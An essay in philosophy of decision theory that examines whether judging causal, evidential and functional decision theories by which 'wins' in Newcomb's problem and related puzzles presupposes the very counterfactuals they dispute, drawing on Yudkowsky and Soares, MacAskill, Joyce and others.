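# Does "winning" presuppose the counterfactuals that rival decision theories dispute?

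## Three decision theories and the standard of winning

Decision theory studies how an agent should rationally choose, given what she believes and wants, when she is unsure what will come of her choice. Most decision theorists agree that she should weight each possible result of an act by its probability and choose the act with the best average result. They disagree about which probabilities to use. The "if" in "how likely is a good result if I do this?" can be understood in several ways, and in a small family of puzzle cases, her choice depends on which one she uses.

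Two theories have dominated the debate since the late 1970s. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that she should choose the act she would be happiest to learn she had chosen. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) added a third, functional decision theory (FDT), on which she should choose as if she were setting the output of her own decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Their main argument for FDT is that people who follow it end up with more of what they want. Checking that claim seems to require knowing how people would have fared had they chosen otherwise, and the three theories give different answers to that question.

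### Expected utility and the word "if"

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. Dollars usually stand in for it in the examples, on the pretence that a second million is worth as much to her as the first. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Write *a* for an act and *s* for a state of the world, meaning some way things might be that affects the outcome. Then

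EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* if *a*) × U(*a* and *s*),

where the sum runs over all the states.

The words "if *a*" are needed because the probability of a state can depend on the act. Paul Weirich, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. The student's mistake is to use the same probability of passing for both acts, when studying raises it. Weirich also describes a coin of unknown bias that has just landed heads. The result is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it doesn't cause the next toss to do so. An act can likewise be evidence of a state without causing it, which raises the question of what sort of dependence should count.

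Yudkowsky and Soares treat the three theories as rival interpretations of this one "if". They take the point from the philosopher James Joyce, who proved a general theorem deriving expected utility from axioms about preference and belief. Joyce observed that the theorem leaves the interpretation of the "if" open. On his account, the theories agree about how to value prospects but differ over "the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

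For EDT the "if" is ordinary conditional probability:

P(*s* | *a*) = P(*s* and *a*) / P(*a*).

The agent supposes that she performs the act, revises all her beliefs as though she had just learned this, and sees how good the world looks. Every correlation between her act and the rest of the world survives the exercise, whatever its source. (The formula has no value when P(*a*) is zero, so she cannot assess an act that she is certain she will not perform.)

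For CDT the "if" is an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes with the operator "do":

P(*s* | do(*a*)).

Here the agent starts from a diagram of what causes what. She sets her act, cuts the arrows that lead into it, and recomputes the probabilities of its effects, leaving all other probabilities unchanged. Causal decision theorists also use other formulations. Robert Stalnaker, for example, proposed using the probability of the counterfactual "if I were to do *a*, then *s* would obtain". According to Weirich, the versions give the same recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold.

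Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between the two readings with a sensible person who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learned that she took the $1, we would suspect that she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who was buying $1 bills for $1,000. Conditional probability captures this inference. Intervention captures the thought that if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would simply have been poorer.

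FDT keeps the intervention and moves it to another place:

P(*s* | do(my algorithm outputs *a*)).

"Algorithm" here means whatever procedure turns the agent's beliefs and goals into a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other to display 7336, but anyone who imagines the sum coming out differently has to imagine both displays changing. The calculators may also both be pink, but their colours are not tied together in this way, because the second would still be pink if the owner of the first had bought a green one. They call the tie between the displays "subjunctive dependence". When comparing options, an FDT agent varies everything that depends in this way on her algorithm's output and holds the rest fixed. She therefore takes into account some correlations that a CDT agent ignores,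 but not all of those that an EDT agent uses.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives nearly the same definition. It describes FDT as CDT amended so that the agent intervenes on her decision rule instead of on the single act, and counts the rule's logical consequences among its effects. Under either definition, she must reason with logical counterfactuals, which are statements of what would be the case if a fixed algorithm gave an output that it does not in fact give. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a full theory of these counterfactuals.

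### Newcomb's problem

In most decisions the three formulas give the same answer, because whatever correlates with the agent's act is something the act causes. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which they give different answers, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone, or both. Earlier, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if and only if he expected her to take that box alone. The predictor has now left, and the agent knows all of this.

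| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent asks how likely the opaque box is to be full, given each choice. If she takes one box, the answer is 99%; if she takes both, it is 1%. So:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

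She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure, evidently a slip, since they get $990,000 from the same sum a few pages later.)

A CDT agent has some credence *q* that the opaque box is full. Her choice cannot alter what the predictor did earlier, so she uses the same *q* for both acts:

- One box: *q* × $1,000,000.
- Two boxes: *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

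Taking both boxes comes out exactly $1,000 ahead for every value of *q*, so she can choose both without knowing how likely it is that the box is full.

An FDT agent's choice depends on how the predictor works. If the predictor succeeds by modelling her reasoning, its prediction depends on her algorithm much as the second calculator's display depends on the sum. Setting the algorithm's output to "one box" then makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "two boxes" makes it 1% likely. The expected payoffs are the same as EDT's, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so she takes one box.

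In these calculations, the three theories agree on the value of the act an agent expects to perform but disagree on the value of the alternative. If a CDT agent knows herself well enough to expect that she will take both boxes, her credence that the opaque box is full is about 1%. She therefore values taking both boxes at $11,000, as EDT and FDT do, but she values taking one box at $10,000, while they value it at $990,000. For an agent who fully expects to take one box, all three theories value that act at $990,000, but taking both boxes is worth $991,000 on CDT and $11,000 on the other two theories.

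Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the point with Carl, a CDT agent who has met a perfect predictor and is walking away with $1,000. Carl says that if he had taken only one box, he would have left with nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares say he would have left a millionaire. They disagree even though both sides know what was in the box, how the predictor works and what Carl did.

So far EDT and FDT have seemed to agree, but they disagree in the smoking lesion problem. It supposes that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent refrains, by the same calculation as in Newcomb's problem, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, and so does an FDT agent, because the lesion does not model her reasoning and so does not depend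 on her algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares do not much like the example, because it requires people who are ignorant of their own desires. An EDT agent who noticed her craving would already have the evidence and could smoke without learning anything more. The two keep the example for its historical importance and later offer other cases against EDT.

### Judging theories by results

Yudkowsky wrote in a January 2008 blog post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, that rationalists should win, and that anyone whose way of thinking keeps giving poor results should change it. In the 2017 paper, Yudkowsky and Soares turn this into a criterion for decision theories. They measure agents by the utility they achieve, meaning "how much utility we expect them to attain, on average", if they face a problem repeatedly. They give other arguments for FDT, such as that its followers never need to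 bind themselves in advance or pay to avoid information, but they think those arguments get their force from the argument from utility. The critical blog post *On Functional Decision Theory* gives a more general form of the criterion: whether a pattern of behaviour is rational depends on how good it is for the agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares present winning as a replacement for dominance, the principle that one should not take an act when another is at least as good in every state and better in some. Two-boxers have traditionally appealed to dominance, and the Newcomb table seems to support them, since two boxes beat one by $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison holds the prediction fixed while the act changes, which is how a CDT agent constructs her hypotheticals. If one instead holds fixed the tie between prediction and algorithm, switching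 from one box to two leaves the agent worse off. Each theory therefore has its own dominance principle, and none of these principles is a neutral way to choose between theories. For that reason they prefer to compare theories by "how much utility they tend to achieve in practice". A reader may wonder whether this standard is circular too.

Still, the standard of winning has an intuitive appeal. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that anyone, whichever decision theory they hold, would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter had adopted the theory whose followers do best. They say it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were a different one, so that loving parents had to hide the textbooks from their children.

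The standard of winning also seems able to settle a dispute that intuition has not. Almost everyone Nozick asked thought the answer was obvious, but they split about evenly, "with people thinking that the opposing half is just being silly". Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of the 2018 essay collection of that name, quotes this line and cites a later survey of professional philosophers. Of the roughly 55% who took a side, about 40% were for one box and 60% for two. In the 2020 round, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports 31% for one box, 39% for two and 31% for some other answer, among 1,071 respondents. Specialists favour two boxes much more strongly. The post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 21% of the 48 decision theorists in the sample were for one box and 73% for two. A one-boxer can read that as expertise or as a professional habit. But she can also point out that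 the minority would leave rich, which does not depend on anyone's intuitions about boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object that intuitions change with how a problem is described. In a problem that goes back to Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she is going to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy but cannot enforce the promise. Many people feel that the rescued traveller should pay. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and one holds a million dollars only if the predictor expected the agent to see the million and still leave the $1,000 in the other box. The usual view is that an agent who sees two full boxes should take both. Yet the two problems have the same structure, because in each a large benefit goes only to people who will later give up a small one. CDT and EDT agents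 keep the $1,000 in both cases, so they mostly die in the desert or find the million missing. FDT agents give up the $1,000 in both cases and mostly do well.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT matches or beats its rivals in "fair" problems, roughly those in which payoffs depend on how the agent behaves and not on which theory produced the behaviour. They say that no theory, including FDT, could win everywhere. They also admit that they have no general-purpose metric for comparing theories and do not yet know, on a formal level, what it means for a decision theory to be optimal.

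### What a ranking has to fix

Without that metric, anyone ranking the theories by results must decide several things, and Newcomb's problem alone shows that these decisions matter.

One question is whether to score dispositions or acts. Weirich points out that a causal decision theorist can think it rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, before any prediction, and still think it irrational to take one box when the time comes. If the scorer rates dispositions, one-boxing wins even by causal decision theory's standard. If she rates the act, with the box already filled or empty, a causal decision theorist will say that two-boxing earns $1,000 more.

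Which choice wins also depends on whom we compare, and the arithmetic is correct either way. Among everyone who meets the predictor, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. But if we compare only people whose opaque boxes had the same contents, each two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than the one-boxers.

The scorer also needs probabilities, which depend on when she judges. When the boxes are transparent, someone who sees that both are full is certain to get $1,001,000 by taking both and $1,000,000 by leaving the $1,000. Before the prediction, however, the expected payoff is about $990,000 for a policy of leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full, and $11,000 for a policy of always taking both.

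Anyone who compares decision theories by how well they win also has to choose the problems to test them on. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the act whose name comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do very well if a predictor paid exactly the people who obeyed it, but nobody would adopt the theory for that reason. Two-boxers say that Newcomb's predictor similarly rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to the choice she foresees, not to how the agent arrives at it. The two sides therefore disagree about which problems should count when judging which theory wins.

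Someone still has to specify the test. MacDermott and colleagues describe how one might collect the data that each theory requires. For EDT, it is enough to watch similar agents in the same situation and record what they choose and what they get. For CDT, one would run a randomised trial, assigning the acts so that the predictor could not foresee the assignment. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxers in the first study would end up far richer. In the second, the assigned act would match the prediction only by chance, and the people told to take both boxes would come out, on average, $1,000 ahead.

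## The charge that the standard is circular

In his 1999 book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, James Joyce imagines a conversation between two people who have just faced a version of Newcomb's problem. A psychologist offered each of them $1,000, having already paid $1,000,000 into the account of anyone he expected to refuse the $1,000. Irene refused and is a millionaire. Rachel, a causal decision theorist, accepted and has only the $1,000. When Irene asks why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that she is not the kind of person the psychologist expects to refuse. She knew this about herself and knew that he knew it, so she had good reason to think there was no million in her account. She took the $1,000, which was the most she could get.

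Rachel and Irene could each say "I did better than I would have otherwise", and each would be right on her own reading of "otherwise". Rachel holds fixed what was in her account. If she had refused the $1,000, she would have gone home with nothing, so she is $1,000 better off. Irene lets the psychologist's forecast vary with her choice. If she had been going to accept, he would have foreseen it and she would have had $1,000 instead of a million, so she is $999,000 better off. By the same reasoning, Rachel thinks Irene passed up $1,000, and Irene thinks Rachel passed up $999,000.

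Ordinary English allows both readings. *Two-boxing is irrational*, a paper in defence of one-boxing, gives the example of a man obsessed with getting eight hours' sleep, who went to bed at midnight and got up at 8. He can truly say that if he had got up at 6, he would have gone to bed at 10. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual, because we adjust the past to fit the supposed act. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave an early formulation of CDT in 1978, exclude backtracking. The paper doubts that this fits normal usage but accepts it as a stipulation, which seems fair, because English usage doesn't determine which reading an agent should act on.

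Irene's second question is whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel admits that she does, since it would have made her rich, but adds that this is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". She thinks one should take the $1,000 whichever type one is.

Yudkowsky quotes the exchange in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* and rejects Rachel's answer. He defines rationality partly as never envying another person's mere choices. One might envy another person's genes if someone rewards genes. But Newcomb's predictor rewards only foreseen choices, so Rachel can envy only a choice that was open to her too, and his advice is to "just do the act you envy."

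Whether Rachel could have got what Irene got depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold the accounts fixed, Irene was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel was choosing between nothing and $1,000, so Rachel envies Irene's better options. If we let the forecast vary with the choice, both women had the same options, a million for refusing the thousand and a thousand for accepting it, and Rachel envies only Irene's choice. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that comparing the earnings of people who follow different rules is relevant only if they all face the same choice. He imagines hosting a dinner at which known followers of CDT choose from a five-star menu and known followers of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT diners eat better, but this is no evidence for CDT. Yudkowsky would say that the psychologist is unlike this host, because he responds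 to foreseen choices and not to professed theories. We still have to decide whether Rachel and Irene faced the same choice before concluding anything from Irene's money, and their two readings of "otherwise" give different answers.

### What "more utility" means in the case for FDT

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, brings a charge of this kind against Yudkowsky and Soares. He has some sympathy with judging theories by the utility they achieve, but he finds that the two use the phrase in several ways. At different points in their paper they claim that:

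- agents who follow FDT get more utility than agents who follow its rivals;
- the kind of agent they favour gets more on average if she faces a problem repeatedly;
- FDT agents get more "in expectation", with no statement of when one should calculate the expectation or by which formula;
- one should prefer the theory that tends to achieve more "in practice";
- FDT does better in "fair" problems, a class that they cannot yet define;
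- an FDT agent rightly gives weight to worlds in which she would have observed something different, even at a cost to herself in the world she is in.

An option can do worse in an agent's actual world but better on average over the worlds she might have been in. One example is leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent and full.

MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares are most often asking which theory would bring an agent the most over her lifetime if she followed it. He objects that this compares procedures for choosing with standards for judging acts, and that the answer depends on what the world is like. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that his daughter followed something else. The answer also depends on what the parent knows. Suppose that long-dead predictors have filled the boxes his daughter will face. If he doesn't know what is inside, he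 hopes she follows EDT or FDT. If he has looked and she hasn't, he hopes she follows CDT, since whatever he saw, taking both boxes brings her $1,000 more. So the loving parents whom Yudkowsky and Soares imagine must not have looked in the boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT in the standard problems. MacAskill replies that this begs the question, because each side already claims that its own act brings more expected utility, as defenders of CDT do for two-boxing. He says the real disagreement is about the right way to understand "expected utility", so the theories are bound to disagree about which of them gets more of it.

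His other example, the smoking lesion problem, needs correcting. He says that adherents of EDT regard smoking as the right act, but on the usual understanding they refrain, because smoking would be bad news. He may have been thinking of the "tickle" defence of EDT, which Huttegger describes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* as the idea that sophisticated agents can break correlations between acts and states by introspecting on their beliefs and desires, in which case EDT would agree with CDT. But a few paragraphs earlier MacAskill hopes that his daughter will follow EDT if she might have a gene that causes cancer, and CDT if he knows that she doesn't have it. That makes sense only if EDT tells her to refrain, so the later remark is probably a slip. Taken literally, it would also weaken his case, because if EDT, CDT and FDT all recommended smoking, there would be no disagreement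 to beg the question about. The charge of circularity succeeds on the usual reading of EDT.

### From expected utility to counterfactuals

MacAskill describes the disagreement as one about expected utility. All parties accept the same payoffs and the same predictor, so they disagree only about how to read the "if" in the formula for expected utility. Anyone who says that two-boxing has more expected utility has therefore already chosen a reading of "if".

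"Counterfactual" doesn't quite fit all three readings. Lewis says in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that one-boxers are convinced by indicative conditionals, such as "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", while two-boxers like himself are convinced by counterfactual ones, such as that he would be $1,000 poorer if he took only one box than he will be after taking both. An evidentialist can accept both sentences. In the dialogue that opens *Riches and Rationality*, Chloe tells Erica, who took one box, that she would be $1,000 richer if she had taken both, whatever the prediction was. Erica agrees but still thinks she chose correctly, because she denies that this counterfactual should have guided her. A defender of FDT is more likely to say that Chloe's sentence is false, as Yudkowsky and Soares say of Carl's claim that one-boxing would have left him with nothing. The disputes are therefore about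 both what would have happened and whether it matters to the choice, and anyone who scores "doing better" has to settle both.

The charge of circularity now looks like this:

1. To say that an agent did better by choosing as she did is to compare her result with the result of an alternative.
2. She did not choose the alternative, so its result depends on how we read "if she had".
3. In the disputed problems, CDT, EDT and FDT differ over that reading.
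4. So a score that relies on one of the readings cannot decide between the theories.

Alan Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, gives a reason to accept the step from alternatives to "if". His target is the moral view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. If you help an old lady across the street when you could have gone to the pub, the trip to the pub has no consequences, because it never took place. Only the act you performed has consequences, so they are trivially the best, and also the worst. To compare the two acts, we must talk about what would have happened if you had gone to the pub.

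Hájek doubts that claims about what would have happened are usually true. For example, he thinks "If you had gone to the pub, this ticket would have won the next lottery" is false of every ticket. His doubt matters less in Newcomb's problem, which stipulates the payoff for each combination of act and prediction. A decision theorist might also avoid the difficulty by using the probabilities of results instead of a single result, which is one of the repairs Hájek considers. But the theorist would then have to say how probable each result is *if* the agent performs the act, and rival theories dispute what that "if" means.

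The premise that doing better involves a comparison with an alternative is easier to resist. Perhaps we can compare Irene with Rachel, who both exist, without considering what either would have had if she had chosen differently. Yudkowsky wants to argue this way when he tells the reader to "Pay attention to the money!" The comparison avoids the counterfactual, at least until we ask whether Irene's money is a reason for Rachel to have refused.

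The argument also does not rule out a good reason, unrelated to any score, to prefer one of the readings. It does not support the idea that CDT, EDT and FDT are equally good.

People who call the standard circular may mean that there are no neutral comparisons, that is, no rankings that stay the same on all three readings. Or they may mean that neutral comparisons exist but don't show which act is rational. MacAskill's remark about the classic cases is closer to the first claim, since he says that the theories will all differ over which does better. Joyce's Rachel makes the second. She admits that Irene is richer, and even that she herself would have been better off as Irene's type, but she denies that this means she should have refused the money.

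These conclusions need different replies. A single ranking that holds under all three readings would refute the claim that no such ranking exists, but it wouldn't persuade Rachel. Answering her requires an argument from the ranking to the act.

### Recomputing the ranking

We can test whether a comparison is neutral by working out the ranking with the evidential "if", then the causal one, then the functional one. If the ranking changes, whoever presented it has relied on a disputed reading, perhaps without noticing.

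Take Irene and Rachel's boasts, with the usual Newcomb figures for agents who foresee their own choices and face a predictor who models their reasoning:

| | Expected payoff of her act | Alternative, on the evidential or functional reading | Alternative, on the causal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irene takes one box | $990,000 | $11,000, so she does $979,000 better | $991,000, so she does $1,000 worse |
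| Rachel takes both boxes | $11,000 | $990,000, so she does $979,000 worse | $10,000, so she does $1,000 better |

The verdict on each woman reverses between the last two columns, so neither "one-boxing does better" nor "two-boxing does better" is neutral when used to rank the two acts.

The difference in size, $979,000 against $1,000, should not sway us, because the $979,000 appears only on readings that Rachel rejects. Nor can we go by the majority of readings. Here EDT and FDT recommend one-boxing, against CDT, while in the smoking lesion problem CDT and FDT recommend smoking, against EDT. A majority rule would therefore favour what happens to be FDT's answer in both cases, and adding a fourth theory might change the majority.

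The functional column is also less secure than the others because it depends on the predictor's method. MacAskill points out that a predictor need not model anyone's reasoning and might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. He thinks an FDT agent would then treat the forecast as a mere correlation and take both boxes, which would move FDT into the causal column. Abram Demski, who defends FDT in the comments on MacAskill's note, is less sure. Suppose that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children and that this is connected with their choices. If a Scottish agent's reasoning had come out differently, the reasoning of those Scots might have too, slightly shifting the national average the predictor relies on. Demski thinks the shift may be too small to change the forecast. Without an agreed theory of logical counterfactuals, it is hard to say which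 of them is right, and therefore what number belongs in the column.

Some comparisons come out the same on all three readings. In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky warns against describing people who refrain from jumping off cliffs as having an unfair advantage over people who jump, because, he says, that redefines winning as obedience to a favoured way of thinking. He is right about cliffs. Jumping causes the fall and is excellent evidence of one, and an agent whose algorithm outputs "jump" will fall too, so refraining wins on every reading. That makes the cliff a poor model for Newcomb's problem, where the ranking changes with the reading.

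The same applies to his attempt to raise the stakes. He asks the reader to imagine a daughter with a disease that is 90% fatal. One box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the other might hold a serum with a 95% chance. He asks whether a parent would still insist on taking both boxes because it is the reasonable thing to do. The higher stakes make one-boxing feel urgent and a wrong choice worse, but they don't show which choice is wrong. A causal decision theorist also cares about the daughter, and thinks that leaving the first serum behind can only reduce her chances.

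More generally, each theory recommends whichever act comes first on its own reading of "if". All three readings can therefore put the same act first only where all three theories recommend it, as at the cliff. Where the theories disagree, no ranking of the available acts by expected utility can be neutral about the winner. A neutral comparison in a disputed problem has to rank something else, such as the amounts that people actually receive or the procedures by which they choose.

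Newcomb's problem may also stretch the notion of a better choice. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* illustrates this with a supposed choice between floating and falling. Nobody thinks a decision theory should gain or lose credit for how it handles this case, because floating is not a choice in the ordinary sense. The post argues that when an idealised choice is too far from an ordinary one, we can no longer rely on intuition to tell us what makes one choice or theory better than another. It treats Newcomb's problem, with its reliable prediction of the agent's act, as such a case. The analogy is imperfect, since the agent can physically take one box or both, while the person in the air cannot float. But it suggests why people who agree about every ordinary decision find it so hard to agree on who wins in Newcomb's problem.

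### Arguing for one of the readings

If a score cannot settle which reading is right, something else might. *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that the counterfactuals two-boxers rely on cannot by themselves justify an act.

Imagine an agent who has decided to take both boxes and now believes that she will. Her aim can only be to get more than she *would* if she were to take one box. She can't be aiming to get the most money, since she is confident that she will get $1 million if she takes one box and $1,000 if she takes two. She can't be aiming to get at least $1,000 either, because she expects one-boxing to achieve that too.

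According to the paper, an aim that we can state only with such a "would" justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it produces an aim that we can state without one. In the paper's example, a businessman wants to do better than his rival would have done in his place. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly, and he believes that his rival would have made $1 million. His aim and this belief together give him the aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out the easy deal but gives him no reason to choose between the other two.

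The two-boxer believes that the opaque box is empty, so she believes that she would get nothing if she took it alone. Her plain aim is therefore to get more than nothing. But she can't deny that she will get more than nothing if she takes one box, because all the evidence suggests that she will then get a million, so her aim doesn't favour two boxes over one. The one-boxer, by contrast, can state her aim plainly as getting a million.

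The argument is ingenious, and it does not depend on counting anyone's winnings. But a two-boxer can reject the principle, as the paper acknowledges, and she has some reason to. The argument against her relies on the claim that she will get more than nothing *if* she takes one box. This is an indicative conditional, the kind that Lewis said convinces one-boxers. Lewis agreed that only counterfactuals support taking two boxes, and he was a two-boxer anyway. So the principle assumes the point in dispute by giving the evidential "if" priority over the causal one. There is also a technical problem, because once the agent is certain that she will take both boxes, the probability of a million given one-boxing is undefined. The paper claims that this probability has not fallen, so she cannot deny that one-boxing will pay. But if the probability is undefined, it is unclear whether she can affirm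 that one-boxing will pay.

### Whether good performance is ever enough

The trouble may extend well beyond Newcomb's problem. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that "winning" gives little guidance about what to believe or how to choose without added assumptions that don't rest on winning. They consider four possible meanings of "winning".

One standard is avoiding dominated strategies, which Clifton and DiGiovanni define as plans that are certain to turn out worse than some other plan. Everyone can agree to avoid these. Many arguments for the usual rules of probability and expected utility appeal to this standard. Dutch book arguments, for example, show that someone with incoherent probabilities will accept a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that such arguments show only that an agent should act *as if* she had some probabilities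 and utilities. They don't establish which probabilities she should have, or that she must calculate with them. She could even use ranges instead of exact probabilities and still avoid every sure loss, if she chose her plans by a suitable rule.

Winning could instead mean performing well in the long run. Some methods provably approach the best possible performance by trying many strategies, observing the results and keeping whatever works. But these proofs assume that one can see the results and recover from mistakes. Neither assumption holds for Clifton and DiGiovanni, who work on AI safety and care about the distant future. For example, we can't learn how often an intervention on a powerful AI system ends in catastrophe by trying it hundreds of times, because we might not recover from the first catastrophe.

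A more modest person might just do what has worked before, but then she needs a reason to expect it to work again. Gut feeling may be a good guide to people's characters but a bad guide to share prices, and we think so because of what we believe about how gut feelings arise. If she defends those beliefs by pointing to their past success, she starts a regress. Clifton and DiGiovanni say she must at some point rely on a principle she finds compelling for other reasons, such as Occam's razor, which gives less weight to more complicated hypotheses.

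Finally, people sometimes say that a theory wins when it gives the answer that already seemed right. For example, someone might feel strongly that refusing to pay is the winning move against a certain kind of blackmailer, and so prefer CDT to EDT. Clifton and DiGiovanni don't object to the intuition, but they don't think it measures performance. If we judge acts by their consequences, the fact that a rule recommends the act that already seemed right is no evidence that the rule leads to good consequences.

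Much of this is less damaging to Yudkowsky and Soares than it first appears. Their puzzles specify the probabilities, so nobody has to choose between hypotheses about how often Newcomb's predictor is right. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't claim that avoiding sure losses settles everything. But Clifton and DiGiovanni's argument shows how much must be added to an outcome standard before it can recommend anything. One way they describe to complete it is to start from probabilities that favour simple hypotheses, update them on the evidence, and maximise expected utility. Even that doesn't settle how to interpret the "if" in expected utility, so CDT, EDT and FDT agents could all adopt it and still disagree about whether to take one box or both.

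Demski gives the best reply to the charge of circularity in his comments on MacAskill's note. He grants that the theories disagree about what maximises utility, and that CDT and EDT are each optimal by their own standards. But he says that the position is not symmetrical. If a CDT or EDT agent could choose the procedure she will use in later problems, she would choose FDT over her own theory in many of the cases Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, while an FDT agent would keep FDT.

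Rachel can check this without borrowing Irene's "otherwise". Suppose that she will meet the predictor next year and that he will study her just before filling the boxes. If she makes herself a one-boxer today, she causes him to expect one-boxing, and her expected payoff is $990,000 instead of $11,000. The evidential and functional readings give the same figures. So here is a ranking that passes the check in a problem where the theories recommend different acts, which refutes the claim that no neutral comparison exists. (Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2008 about an AI that can rewrite its own code. If it followed CDT and expected to face Newcomb's problem, it would turn itself into a one-boxer.)

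Demski's reply is weaker if the predictor studied Rachel last year. Nothing she does today can cause a different prediction, so by her own standard she has no reason to become a one-boxer for that meeting. She would adopt a procedure of taking one box if the prediction came after her change of mind and two boxes if it came before. This procedure differs from FDT, though the two agree in many cases.

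Even where the ranking is neutral, Rachel can accept it and still say, as she did to Irene, that it is good to be the type who refuses but irrational to refuse. Demski thinks that the best procedures, policies and acts should fit together, so a theory is defective if it implies that its followers should adopt another. This demand is attractive, but it is a principle about rationality of the sort that Clifton and DiGiovanni say we cannot avoid, and Irene's money does not establish it.

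## Choosing what to score: acts, agents or procedures

When Rachel tells Irene that it is good to be the type who refuses but irrational to refuse, she judges a type of person and then an act. Philosophers call whatever they are evaluating an "evaluative focal point". MacAskill uses the idea in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* to explain what he finds unclear in the case for FDT. Ethicists and decision theorists mostly evaluate acts, but they can also evaluate characters, motives, beliefs or sets of rules.

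A theory can also evaluate something indirectly. The philosopher Brad Hooker judges sets of rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best set, so the right act may have worse consequences than another act open to the agent. MacAskill couldn't tell from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper whether FDT evaluates acts, agents or decision procedures, or whether it evaluates acts directly. If FDT resembles Hooker's theory, the claim that it gets the most utility is a claim about procedures, and an act that FDT recommends might yield less utility than the alternative.

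MacAskill also distinguishes a criterion of right action from a method for deciding what to do. In chess, the winner is whoever checkmates the opponent's king, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play worse than one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, an act utilitarian thinks the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but she may do more good by following a rule like "almost never lie" than by calculating each time. Learning that utilitarianism is true could even make someone worse at promoting wellbeing, if other people came to think she would use them.

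Moral philosophers have long used this distinction to defend consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts by their results. Toby Ord's Oxford dissertation *Consequentialism and Decision Procedures* (2005) describes the dispute. Critics call consequentialism self-defeating, because people who try to apply it may predictably produce worse results than people who follow some other moral theory. Its defenders reply that it requires us to decide in whatever way leads to the best outcome, even if that means not always calculating.

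A causal decision theorist can say the same about Newcomb's problem, but the chess example fits it imperfectly. Rules of thumb make up for a chess player's limited ability to calculate, and with unlimited time she could drop them and work out which moves lead to checkmate. A CDT agent who never miscalculates still averages $11,000 against Newcomb's predictor. She is more like the utilitarian whom people have stopped trusting. More thinking won't help her, because the predictor responds to what she is disposed to do.

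### The daughter argument

Yudkowsky and Soares say that we would all be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and they argue from this claim about procedures to a claim about rational acts. Their argument requires both that FDT is the best theory for her to follow and that the best theory to follow is also the correct account of which acts are rational.

MacAskill attacks both. His examples of burnt FDT followers and parents who have looked inside the boxes showed that the best theory for her depends on her world and on what the parent knows. He adds that the best procedure for a real person won't look like CDT, EDT or FDT. He says he is very glad he doesn't run any of them himself, because no human brain could do the calculations at every moment. He mostly relies on rough heuristics. Even when he works out an expected value explicitly, he doesn't consider every possible act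 and state of the world, which would take years.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they are comparing idealised agents who have unlimited time to think. That would answer the point about heuristics, but it would weaken the appeal to the daughter, because a parent wants her to have whatever would work for a person with an ordinary brain.

Against the second premise, MacAskill says that CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts, so a procedure to run is not their rival.

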